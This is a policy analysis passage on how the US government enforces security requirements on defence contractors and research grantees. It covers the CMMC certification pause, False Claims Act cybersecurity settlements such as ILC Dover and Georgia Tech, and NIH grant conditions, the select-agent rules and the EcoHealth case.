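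The CMMC clause becomes automatic in November 2028 in contracts involving the protected information. The original schedule already had the last phase starting then, although Kiteworks presents the date as a two-year postponement. The suspension removed the outside checks that would have come before that phase, and the department has not said whether the 2028 requirement will include them.

In accounting, the department is moving the other way and plans to accept certification by independent accounting firms in place of its own reviews of contractors' business systems. Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* summarises the 14 September memo behind this change. So the department doesn't object to private checkers in general, but accounting firms are plentiful and many companies already pay one.

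### What a certificate costs

Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because they cover different things. When the department announced the suspension, it cited figures from the Small Business Administration, which represents small firms within the government. According to MeriTalk, those figures were $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself.

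If the two estimates describe otherwise similar companies, the outside assessment adds about $205,000, and roughly two-thirds of the bill remains without it. Much of the rest presumably pays for securing the network and documenting the work, which clause 7012 requires anyway. Suspending Phase 2 therefore saves a compliant company much less than the headline figure, though it saves far more for a company that was not complying and hopes nobody will check.

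PreVeil's *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* puts the assessment alone at $30,000 to $50,000 per company, or $2.4 billion to $4 billion every three years for 80,000 companies. PreVeil sells compliance products to small firms, so it has a reason to describe assessment as the part of the compliance cost that needs reform.

Small contractors described their costs to a House subcommittee on 18 November. According to MeriTalk, Lyndon Lattie said his five-person company, SmartCert, had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any repairs needed to pass. That is almost $40,000 per employee. A company with 500 employees would pay more in total but much less per employee, because every company has to write a security plan and set up the same basic controls.

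Allison Giddens, co-owner of Win-Tech, a precision manufacturer in Georgia, was worried about her suppliers. A heat-treatment shop needs the engineering drawing to do its work, and she said companies can't remove the sensitive details without making the drawing useless. If the shop can't afford to meet the requirements, Win-Tech may lose one of the few suppliers able to do the job.

Taxpayers will eventually bear some of these costs. In Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), Stacy Bostjanick, a defence official who worked on the programme, said contractors would pass the cost on to the government through their rates. Large contractors can do this fairly easily, but small ones have to find the money before they know whether they will win any work.

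### Too few assessors

Even companies willing to pay might have had to wait for an assessment. The Cyber AB had authorised only 92 assessment firms by December 2025, according to *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026). If 80,000 companies each needed a new certificate every three years, each of the 92 firms would have to complete about 290 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the programme needed thousands of assessors.

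GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) had warned in March that the department should plan for outside factors that could hold the programme back, the main one being the supply of assessors. The department could have dealt with the shortage by slowing the rollout, for instance by starting with contracts that involve the most sensitive designs. The suspension may also make the shortage worse, because firms have little reason to train assessors for work that might never come.

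### What the review found

The task force asked the industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Davies said on 9 September that more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some degree of reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This support counts for less because many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments.

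One of the two main lessons Davies drew was that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment shows only how a company was doing on that day. She wanted checks that keep up with the threat. Her criticism is fair, but it applies at least as much to a Level 2 self-assessment, which a company also carries out every three years.

Her other lesson was that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a factory running during a cyberattack. The department could fix this by changing what the programme requires, regardless of who does the checking.

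DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported that Davies had committed to publishing the task force's report. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems. One of its conclusions, Lattie told the House subcommittee, was that clearer marking of CUI could do the most to cut the number of companies facing these costs.

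Defence offices often mark information carelessly. If an office marks a whole package of drawings as CUI when only one page needs protection, every company that receives the package has to secure all of it. The department's own officials have acknowledged that inconsistent marking is a problem. Giddens wanted agencies to mark information accurately at the start, and to let subcontractors ask the government questions directly and get answers by a set deadline.

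Lattie and another witness also proposed secure online workspaces, where small suppliers could view drawings without building their own protected systems. This would reduce the number of networks to check, but it would not cover the printed drawings that machinists still need on the shop floor.

Better marking and shared workspaces would help under any system of checking, but neither would show whether the remaining companies were reporting their scores honestly. Lattie asked the government to "aim the bar at the information that matters", but he didn't want weaker requirements.

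### The case for outside assessors

Two years before the suspension, MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, argued that independent, in-person audits were fundamental to ensuring that contractors followed clause 7012. MITRE expected CMMC to apply to contractors like itself, so it was recommending a burden it expected to share.

An outside assessor asks for evidence and has seen how other companies fail. The machine shop's owner may believe that the IT supplier runs the scans, and a self-assessment gives the owner little reason to check. Government inspectors would ask the same questions as an outside assessor, and the company would not pay their fee, but there are too few inspectors to visit 80,000 companies.

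The Cyber AB told the task force that a market-based programme led by industry was the opposite of bureaucracy, but agreed that the programme should cut unnecessary cost and duplicate paperwork. The Cyber AB has an interest in keeping outside assessments, since it would lose much of its purpose if they ended. Still, private firms could probably add staff faster than the government, provided they expected demand to last.

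Some small suppliers will still need a certificate to keep their customers, whatever the Pentagon decides. In a survey by Redspin, which sells these assessments, 78.2 percent of respondents already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one after the pause, while about 22 percent had delayed or slowed down. Only 23.3 percent of main contractors said they were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Companies that care about certification were probably more likely to answer, so the survey may overstate demand for it.

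The main objection, apart from cost, is that the contractor chooses the assessor. An assessment firm known for failing the contractors it assesses could lose business to a more lenient one. The programme's rules bar assessors from certifying a company they have recently advised, and the Cyber AB can withdraw a firm's accreditation. These safeguards work better against obvious conflicts of interest than against an assessor who accepts a weak explanation. The assessor also works mostly within the boundary the company has drawn around its sensitive systems, and may never learn about devices outside it, such as a laptop at home.

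It is also unclear how much the certificates improve security. Phase 2 never began, so there is no record of whether companies that had to pass an outside assessment suffered fewer thefts than those that only scored themselves.

### Canada's version

In March 2025, Canada launched the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification, a similar three-level programme for its defence suppliers. Companies assess themselves at the first level, accredited outside firms assess them at the second, and the defence ministry assesses them at the third.

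Canada chose the Standards Council of Canada, a government-owned corporation that already accredits testing laboratories and inspection bodies in other fields, to accredit the assessors. The United States relied on a new nonprofit created for CMMC. The Canadian arrangement may make it easier to trust the assessors' independence, but it doesn't solve the problem of who pays them. Canada also based its requirements on the third revision of the NIST standard, while the Pentagon still uses the second, so a Canadian machine shop that sells to both governments may have to satisfy two largely similar versions.

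### Combining the checks

The Pentagon could use different checkers for different suppliers. PreVeil proposes that small companies assess themselves, keep evidence for auditors to inspect and face real consequences for false statements, while larger companies continue to use outside assessors. This would spare the firms least able to pay the cost of an outside assessment, but size is a poor guide to risk, because a five-person company may hold the drawings for a critical part of a missile. It would make more sense to require outside assessments where the information is most sensitive, and to help the smallest of those companies pay for them.

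The other companies could assess themselves if the government rechecked some of them at random. They would know that a visit was possible and would have to keep proof of what they claimed. Rechecking a random sample of 400 companies would also show, to within about five percentage points, what share of the 80,000 had reported a false score. If that share were small, the department would have good reason to let most of them assess themselves.

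## What does liability for false security claims add?

ILC Dover, which made the Apollo spacesuits, and a related company, ILC Astrospace, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million to settle a case over the security of their computers. ILC's former director of cybersecurity, Philip Root, started the case by suing under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against contractors who defraud the government. The act lets a private citizen sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Root will receive $2.35 million, as Starks reported in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet* (2026).

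The government alleged that ILC billed the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA from 2018 to 2024 while knowingly breaking the security terms of their contracts. Consultants had told ILC in November 2018 that its systems lacked dozens of required controls. According to *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, ILC would have scored minus 59 out of a possible 110, and 21 by September 2024. ILC reported neither score to the Defense Department. It also stored engineering and manufacturing documents with a cloud provider without making sure the provider met federal security standards.

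The government did not allege that anyone had stolen the documents. Artiga-Purcell (2026), in *Defense Contractor Deal Shows Cyber Attestations' FCA Risk*, notes that the government's announcement described no breach. ILC did not admit liability. Its parent company, Ingersoll Rand, said it had inherited the problem when it bought ILC Dover in June 2024 and had fixed it by that October. Even so, the settlement is more than 60 times the fine that NNSA proposed for Sandia's operator in 2022.

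### How a broken promise becomes fraud

A contractor that ignores a security clause has breached its contract but has not necessarily committed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, the government or a whistleblower has to prove four things.

- **A claim.** Somebody must have asked for federal money. An invoice is the usual example, and a subcontractor's bill to the main contractor can count if federal money pays for it.
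- **Falsity.** The contractor may have lied outright, for instance by posting a false security score to win the contract. It may also have sent an invoice that was misleading because it left out an important violation.
- **Knowledge.** The contractor must have known about the falsehood, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. An honest mistake is not enough, but nobody has to prove that the contractor set out to cheat.
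- **Materiality.** The falsehood must have been capable of influencing the government's decision to pay.

The Supreme Court explained materiality in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager covered by Medicaid had died of a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, where unlicensed staff saw patients without proper supervision. The clinic had billed for counselling without disclosing that its staff lacked the required qualifications. The court held unanimously that such a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific statements about the service but fails to disclose a violation that makes those statements misleading.

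But the court also described materiality as a demanding standard that minor violations do not meet. A contract that makes compliance a condition of payment helps the government's case but does not prove materiality by itself. The case is stronger if the agency usually refuses to pay contractors that break the same rule. If the agency knew about the violation and paid in full anyway, the court considered that very strong evidence that the rule was not material.

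The test gives contractors a good reason to disclose security gaps before they bill, since they are then much less exposed to liability than if they hide them. It also means lax supervision can weaken a later fraud case. If an agency never asks about security and keeps paying contractors it knows are failing, it will struggle to persuade a court that security affected its decision to pay.

### From an invoice to damages

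Suppose a machine shop has a two-year, $2.4 million contract to make aircraft parts for the Air Force and sends an invoice for $100,000 every month. It won the contract after reporting a perfect security score of 110, which its owner believed. After six months, its IT supplier warns the owner in writing that many of the controls don't exist and that the true score is minus 40. The owner ignores the letter, leaves the old score in the government's database and sends the remaining 18 invoices.

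The first six invoices were probably an honest mistake, unless the owner had been reckless in trusting the score. The government would argue that the other 18, which are claims for a total of $1.8 million, were misleading because the shop asked for full payment without disclosing that it was breaking the security terms. The letter proves what the owner knew. To show that the violation was material, the government would point out that it requires a score before it awards a contract. The shop would reply that no Air Force official had ever asked about its network.

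The government can recover three times its loss, but the loss is hard to measure because the parts work. The shop might argue that the Air Force lost only the part of the price that should have paid for security, say $10,000 a month. The government might argue that it would not have paid such an insecure shop anything.

| | The shop's estimate | The government's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss over 18 invoices | $180,000 | $1,800,000 |
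| Three times the loss | $540,000 | $5,400,000 |
| Penalties of $5,000 per invoice | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| **Total** | **$630,000** | **$5,490,000** |

The $5,000 is the minimum penalty in the text of the statute, before the adjustment for inflation, so the real penalties would be higher.

A shop facing that range would probably settle. ILC paid twice the $6.5 million listed as restitution in its settlement agreement. At the same multiple of its own estimate of the loss, the machine shop would pay $360,000. If an employee had filed the suit and the Justice Department had taken it over, the employee would get 15 to 25 percent, or $54,000 to $90,000. The share rises to 25 to 30 percent if the department declines to take over and the employee pursues the case alone.

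### The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative

Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, announced the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative on 6 October 2021. According to the Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*, the initiative targets those who knowingly supply deficient cybersecurity products or services, misrepresent their own security, or break their duties to monitor and report incidents. By Arnold & Porter's count, ILC was the initiative's 17th settlement, and whistleblowers had started 11 of the cases. Johnson Controls, a building services company, settled two more whistleblower suits ten days later. Counted as one settlement, these would bring the whistleblower cases to 12 of 18.

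| Contractor and date of settlement | Sum | Main allegations | Period | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILC, November 2026 | $13 million | Missing controls and security plans; unchecked cloud storage | 2018–2024 | None described |
| Johnson Controls, November 2026 | $5 million | Poor control over access to protected information; inadequate security plans | 2018–2025 | None described in the federal case |
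| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | $2.04 million | A network that did not meet NIST SP 800-171 | 2020–2023 | None described |
| Logzone, June 2026 | $507,144 | A reported score of 110, when government assessors found minus 170 | 2021–2025 | None |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, September 2025 | $875,000 | No antivirus software in a laboratory; a score for a system that did not exist | Until December 2021 | None |

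Johnson Controls supplied heating, ventilation and other building services under 25 federal contracts and subcontracts. *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026), by Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, describes the government's complaint that the company did not know enough about its own systems to control who could see protected data. Johnson Controls also agreed to pay $5.48 million to settle a private class action by people whose personal information was exposed in a data breach (Aljets (2026), *Johnson Controls settles data breach class action for $5.48 million*). The lawyers' accounts of the federal case do not connect the two cases.

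The Honeywell case concerned a single network. The whistleblower, former employee Rachel Tenney, will receive $375,823, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* reports that in the Logzone case, the Defense Contract Management Agency itself found the false score and there was no known whistleblower.

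Some of the larger settlements came in 2025. In March, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, paid $4.6 million over missing controls, among other failures (EnforceMintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under The False Claims Act In 2025*). In May, several defence companies, including Raytheon, paid $8.4 million (A&O Shearman's *Defense Contractors To Pay $8.4 Million To Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* (2025)). Illumina paid $9.8 million over allegations that it sold the government gene sequencers with vulnerable software (Hogan Lovells' *Recent developments in FCA cybersecurity enforcement for government contractors*).

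Arnold & Porter and Crowell & Moring call the ILC settlement the largest of its kind. However, the IT company Hill ASC agreed to pay $14.75 million in July 2025, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Recent Cybersecurity FCA Settlement Demonstrates Heightened FCA Risk to Government Contractors* (2025). The two firms presumably leave out the Hill settlement because it was largely about how Hill billed agencies for technology services.

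### A university laboratory without antivirus software

The Astrolavos Lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology did sensitive research on cyber defence for the Pentagon. According to the government, the lab didn't run antivirus software on its computers until December 2021. The professor in charge didn't want the software, and the university allegedly approved his refusal even though this broke federal rules and its own policies.

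The university also reported a score of 98 for its whole campus in December 2020. The government alleged that the university had no campus-wide computer system to score and had assessed a "fictitious" environment that would never hold defence information. Two senior members of the university's cybersecurity team sued, and the government joined them in 2024. The two team members shared $201,250 of the settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud*.

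Unlike most contractors, Georgia Tech fought the case in court before it settled. Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* (2025) summarises its defence. The university argued that its research involved no controlled unclassified information, so the security clauses didn't apply, and that its invoices made no specific statements that could be false. It also argued, under the *Escobar* test, that the Pentagon had never asked about the laboratory's controls or tried to verify the score, and had kept paying after learning of the alleged violations.

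The case went to mediation before the judge ruled on any of this. The university's research corporation paid less than 3 percent of the contracts' roughly $31 million value. Crowell & Moring thinks the low sum may reflect the strength of the defence and the lack of a breach, which made it harder to show that the government had lost money. The firm defends contractors, so it has some interest in that reading, but the sum was small by the standards of these cases.

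### Is it fair to sue over vague requirements?

Contractors object that they can face triple damages for misreading rules that the government wrote badly, such as the duty to provide "adequate security" for information that agencies mark inconsistently. Georgia Tech's first argument was essentially about what information the rules covered.

The main reply is that the False Claims Act requires knowledge. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed. A company that honestly misreads an unclear clause is therefore not liable for fraud, but one that thought it was breaking the clause can still be liable even if its lawyers later find a reading under which it complied.

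Most of the alleged conduct was also far from borderline. Nobody needs a precise definition of "adequate" to tell a score of minus 170 from one of 110, or to see that a laboratory with no antivirus software has breached a requirement to run it. So the objection is a weak defence of the companies that have settled. It is stronger as a criticism of the pressure to settle, because a company with a reasonable defence may still pay to avoid the risk of triple damages. Few cases go to court, so judges have had little chance to rule on which readings of the security clauses are acceptable, and clearer contracts would help both sides.

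### Employees instead of inspectors

The great advantage of the False Claims Act is that it rewards people who already know about the problem for reporting it. The person who runs a network knows its weaknesses even if the company left that network out of its assessment. The reward can be large enough to justify risking a career. Brian Markus, a former employee of the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, received $2.6 million of that company's $9 million settlement in 2022, according to Compliance Week.

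Whistleblowers do risk retaliation, though. Root alleged that he raised his concerns inside ILC without result and that the company fired him for it. ILC appears to have paid $180,000 to settle that part of the dispute.

A fraud suit under the act can also cover conduct going back at least six years, and sometimes up to ten, whereas a fee cut is no use once the government has closed out a contract. New owners can inherit the liability, so investors have a reason to examine a contractor's security before buying the company. Companies that come forward can pay less. The Justice Department credited Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, and its private equity owner for cooperating when they agreed to pay $1.75 million.

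The threat of a lawsuit may discourage companies from looking for weaknesses. ILC's consultants gave it an accurate list of its failings, which the government then used as evidence of what ILC knew. A cynical manager might conclude that it is better not to hire consultants. That would be risky, since deliberate ignorance also counts as knowledge, but a small company that had never looked very hard could be hard to catch.

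Contractors remain liable for false security claims while the Pentagon's outside assessments are suspended. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that ILC's alleged failures came before the certification programme and concerned duties that still apply. But lawsuits are a poor substitute for the assessments because they come so late.

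### Late and indirect

ILC settled eight years after its consultants first warned it. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid almost four years after the laboratory started running antivirus software. The settlements could not have recovered any files that a foreign government had copied in the meantime. The $13 million did not repair ILC's network either. According to ILC's parent company, the network had met the requirements for two years by then.

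The Justice Department is trying to reward some informants sooner. Crowell & Moring reports that a programme announced in October 2026 will pay $10,000 to $30,000 for useful tips around the time prosecutors file criminal charges. This could bring in criminal cases earlier, but it won't speed up civil suits like the one against ILC.

The act also targets dishonesty, which is only loosely related to weak security. A company might truthfully report a score of minus 59 and still win a contract. It would be a tempting target for spies, but the government would have trouble suing it for fraud, having known the score when it agreed to pay. It would be easier to sue a company that protects its files well but claims to have a written security plan that it never finished.

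Many cases have centered on documents. *Paper Trail Liability* (2026), by Steptoe, another law firm, counts at least six settlements since October 2024 in which a missing or deficient security plan or repair plan was a central allegation. Steptoe argues that the paperwork matters because a company that has not mapped its systems will struggle to protect them. That is plausible, and Johnson Controls may be an example. But a company could also respond to these cases by writing better documents and changing little else.

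There is no good evidence on whether the settlements have made contractors more secure. There are too few settlements to show a trend, and several of the companies that settled kept billing for years after the initiative began. A supplier with thousands of competitors in the same position probably still thinks a lawsuit is unlikely.

### Can private citizens sue for the government?

Defendants have also challenged the constitutionality of whistleblower suits. In September 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, ruled that the whistleblower provisions violate the Constitution and dismissed *Zafirov*, a Medicare fraud case. She reasoned that a person who sues for the United States exercises executive power and must therefore be properly appointed as a federal officer. The whistleblower and the government appealed.

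Defenders of the law reply that Congress has allowed such suits since the 1790s. They add that whistleblowers hold no office and that the Justice Department can take over a case or ask the court to dismiss it. Several appeals courts had upheld the provisions before the Florida decision, which did not bind judges elsewhere. The suits against ILC, Johnson Controls and Honeywell all settled two years after that decision.

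If the Supreme Court adopted Mizelle's view, the Justice Department could still bring its own cases. But it would no longer have the kind of private suit that led to about two-thirds of the cybersecurity settlements, and would depend more on government inspectors to find false scores, as they did at Logzone.

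## Can research funding carry security conditions?

Universities do most of their federally funded research under grants, which give an agency fewer ways to punish poor security than a contract does. A university normally earns no profit on a grant, so the agency has no performance fee to cut. But universities use grants to pay scientists and buy equipment, and they have to go back to the same agencies for the next award, so few large research universities could afford to refuse security conditions.

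### Extra conditions, then loss of funds

A university accepts the terms of a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it draws the money. If the university looks risky, NIH can add stricter terms for that university alone. The government-wide rule, section 200.208 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Specific conditions*), lets an agency do this based on its own risk assessment or the recipient's record of complying with earlier awards. The agency can demand more reports, require approval before particular steps, or pay only after the university has spent the money. It must explain why it is adding the condition and what the university has to do to get it removed.

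If extra conditions can't fix the problem, the agency can take harsher measures under section 200.339. eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance* allows it to withhold payments until the recipient corrects the breach, refuse to pay for the affected work, and suspend or end the award. The agency can also start proceedings to debar the recipient, which would temporarily exclude it from awards across the federal government.

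Suppose a university has a $3 million NIH grant to study a virus, on terms that require it to log everyone who opens the freezer where the virus is stored. An auditor finds that nobody has filled in the log for two months. NIH could ask for a copy of the log every month and hold back approval for new experiments. If the log stayed blank, NIH could stop paying and eventually end the grant, without having to prove that anyone took a sample. But the virus would still be in the freezer, and the university would no longer have to keep the log for NIH. Ending a grant is therefore a poor way to secure dangerous material unless another rule still applies.

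### The NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA

NIH's best-known condition for biological laboratories is mainly about safety. In 1976 it issued guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. An institution that takes NIH money for such research must follow the guidelines in all of its recombinant work, including projects that a company or a foundation pays for.

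An institution that receives NIH funding for recombinant research must set up a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two from outside the institution, to review experiments and decide how strictly to contain them. It must also report serious accidents and violations to NIH. If one laboratory breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end funding for recombinant research across the whole institution, or require its advance approval for each project.

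This gives NIH wide coverage with few staff, because the institution does most of the checking. The arrangement has the same weakness as the contractor assurance systems at the nuclear sites, since most committee members work alongside the scientists whose plans they review. A biotechnology company that takes no NIH money can ignore the guidelines, unless another funder or a local law requires it to follow them.

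In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH promises a stronger role for the biosafety committees and fewer administrative requirements for low-risk research. Comments closed on 19 October. The change would close a gap in the current guidelines, which don't cover a laboratory that grows a dangerous natural virus without altering its genes.

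### Select agents

The government classifies some pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, as "select agents" because it considers them severe threats to public health or agriculture. Congress created the current programme for controlling them in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run the programme, which applies regardless of who funds the research because it is regulation.

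| | NIH Guidelines | Select agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Institutions that take NIH money for recombinant research | Anyone who holds a listed agent, with limited exemptions |
| Main concern | Accidental exposure and release | Theft and misuse as well as accidents |
| Approval of staff | The institution decides | The government approves each person with access, after an FBI check |
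| Who inspects | Mostly the institution's own committee | Federal inspectors |
| Consequence of a breach | Loss of NIH funds, or closer control by NIH | Loss of permission to hold the agents, fines of up to $500,000 for an institution before adjustment for inflation, and possible prosecution |

The programme can stop work even at the government's own laboratories. In 2019 the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, halted its research on select agents after a CDC inspection found that it did not meet biosafety standards (Britzky 2019). NIH could not have stopped this research by withdrawing a grant, because the Army pays for the institute.

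The select agent rules are weaker against new dangers. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list, although certain laboratory-made hybrids of it and the original SARS virus are. The government normally has to amend its regulations to add an agent, but a funding agency can write a condition for a single risky experiment on an unlisted virus. NIH did this in 2016 for a project at EcoHealth Alliance.

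### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan notebooks

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, won an NIH grant in 2014 to study how bat coronaviruses might infect people. It passed about $600,000 of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a subaward, the grant equivalent of a subcontract. NIH therefore relied on EcoHealth to enforce the terms.

Under the 2016 condition, EcoHealth had to stop an experiment and alert NIH if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original strain. Although the condition set a numerical limit, the two sides later disagreed about whether EcoHealth had complied. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. EcoHealth replied that it had described the experiment in its 2018 progress report and that NIH had not objected.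 It also disputed whether the measurements in the mice showed viral growth.

EcoHealth submitted its next progress report in August 2021, almost two years late. It blamed a fault in NIH's online system, but NIH later said that its own records did not support this. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, audited three NIH awards to EcoHealth worth about $8 million. In the results, published in January 2023, the inspector general faulted EcoHealth for the late report and NIH for not following it up in time. The audit also found $89,171 in costs that EcoHealth should not have charged to the government.

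In November 2021, NIH asked EcoHealth for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks and electronic files on the experiments. EcoHealth passed on the request, but the institute did not hand over the records, so NIH terminated the subaward in August 2022. The threat of termination gave NIH little leverage by then, because it had stopped the funding more than two years earlier.

NIH had also made mistakes when it first tried to punish EcoHealth. It terminated the whole grant in April 2020, then reinstated and immediately suspended it that July. The inspector general concluded that the termination was improper because NIH had not given a valid reason or the required information about how to appeal.

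HHS debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years in September 2023. In January 2025 it debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. The case shows how poorly NIH could supervise a distant laboratory, but it is not evidence that the grant caused the pandemic. NIH has said that the viruses studied under the grant could not have become SARS-CoV-2 because they were too distantly related to it.

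NIH has since changed its terms to require foreign subrecipients, from 2024, to give the main recipient access to their notebooks and data at least once a year. It had first proposed access every three months, which would have given a laboratory less time to build up records that nobody else had seen. In May 2025 NIH announced that it would stop funding foreign laboratories through subawards and give them separate, linked awards instead, so that it would deal with them directly. Direct awards simplify the legal relationship, but NIH still cannot compel a laboratory in another country to open its files.

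### Fort Detrick's other laboratory stops work

NIH has far more control over the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, which is separate from the Army institute there. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, owns the programme and hires a contractor to supply much of the staff. Scientific papers from the facility name Laulima Government Solutions as the main contractor. The facility is one of the few places in the world that can do medical imaging on animals infected with the most dangerous viruses.

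HHS halted research there at 5 p.m. on 29 April 2025, and an official confirmed the pause to Fox News. The halt followed a 10 March incident in which one worker damaged a colleague's protective equipment, according to press reports at the time that cited unnamed officials. HHS stopped the work by giving an order, much as NNSA did when it suspended nuclear operations at Y-12 after the break-in. It did not need to withdraw a grant or win a lawsuit.

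Restarting has been much slower. Maryland lawmakers wrote to HHS and NIH on 18 March 2026 (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026). They understood that the stand-down was over but asked when it had ended, what the FBI's investigation had found, and whether any safety procedures had changed. They also asked what had happened to the facility's 168 staff and how many of them were contractors. That month, WFMD, a local radio station, described the laboratory as largely inactive.

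Some of the delay may have little to do with safety. NIAID has moved the facility into a different division, and *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website* (Van Beusekom, 2026) reports that staff also expected the institute to give biodefence a lower priority. That makes it hard to tell whether the facility was idle because of an unrepaired fault or because its owner wanted less of the work. Section 200.208 would require HHS to tell a university its reasons and the conditions for reopening. If HHS had published the same information about this facility, the question would be easier to answer.

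### The May 2025 order on biological research

A week after the halt, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. It told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend such research in the United States until the White House had written a new policy. The term covers work that makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, or has certain similar results, if it could have serious consequences for society.

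The order also told agencies to put four terms in every life science grant and contract:

- The recipient agrees that compliance with the order is material to the government's decision to pay, which would help the government in a False Claims Act suit.
- The recipient certifies that it does not operate, take part in or fund dangerous research abroad that breaks the order.
- The government may treat a violation by a scientist as a violation by the scientist's employer.
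- A violator may lose its current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life science grants for up to five years.

The penalties are severe enough for a university to take seriously, but it is less clear what the duty requires. A scientist often can't know in advance whether a change to a virus will make it more dangerous, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a serious consequence. A university also has thousands of researchers with their own foreign partners. To sign the certification honestly, it would need to know about work its grants office has never paid for.

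Agencies began enforcing the order before the definition was settled. NIH gave the institutions it funds until 30 June 2025 to identify work that might qualify. By July, according to press reports, it had flagged about 40 projects, including studies of tuberculosis, and was asking scientists to pause them. The White House then missed its September deadline for the permanent rules that were supposed to replace the suspension. Scientists therefore had to decide which experiments to stop without the detailed criteria promised in the order.

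### Research-security programmes

Other conditions are meant to stop foreign governments from stealing or improperly influencing research. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 required institutions receiving more than $50 million a year in federal research support to certify that they have a research-security programme. Guidelines issued by the White House science office in July 2024 require the programme to cover cybersecurity, foreign travel security, and training in research security and, where they apply, export controls.

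The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added firmer duties. Scientists applying for federal research money must complete security training, and agencies may not fund people who take part in "malign" foreign talent programmes. These are recruitment schemes, linked to countries such as China, that ask scientists to pass on research improperly or hide the relationship. An agency can check a disclosure form against published papers fairly easily, and a false answer may be a crime.

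The programmes themselves are harder to check, because universities certify their own compliance and the cybersecurity part gives them much more freedom than the 110 requirements that defence suppliers must meet. The approach is lighter because most university research is meant for publication, and since 1985 federal policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify it if secrecy is needed. Strict controls on a laboratory that publishes everything would slow it down without protecting much, but the same university may also hold unpublished designs or dangerous materials.

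Universities must now consider these duties alongside many others. National Law Review's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* describes new grant terms on diversity programmes, immigration, boycotts and foreign influence, and notes that some apply to a whole institution. A university may accept a term on locked laboratories but go to court over one on diversity, so combining the two terms could delay the security measures.

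### Authority, notice and reach

An agency can impose only the conditions that Congress has authorised. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the first Trump administration could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials, because Congress had not approved that condition. The May 2025 order may have the same weakness, because a president's order can instruct agencies but cannot give them powers over grantees that no statute provides.

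The recipient also has to know what conditions it is accepting. In *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981), a case about federal money for the states, the Supreme Court compared federal funding to a contract and held that Congress must state its conditions unambiguously. An agency would have a weak basis for taking back a grant under a term requiring "appropriate security" if it had never explained what the term meant.

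Conditions that reach beyond the funded work are riskier, particularly if they concern speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), groups funded to fight HIV abroad challenged a law that required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court ruled for them six to two, holding that Congress could decide what its money paid for but could not use the money to make a private group profess the government's beliefs as its own. In 2020, the court held that the groups' legally separate foreign affiliates had no such constitutional right. A foreign laboratory therefore probably could not use the 2013 ruling to resist an American condition.

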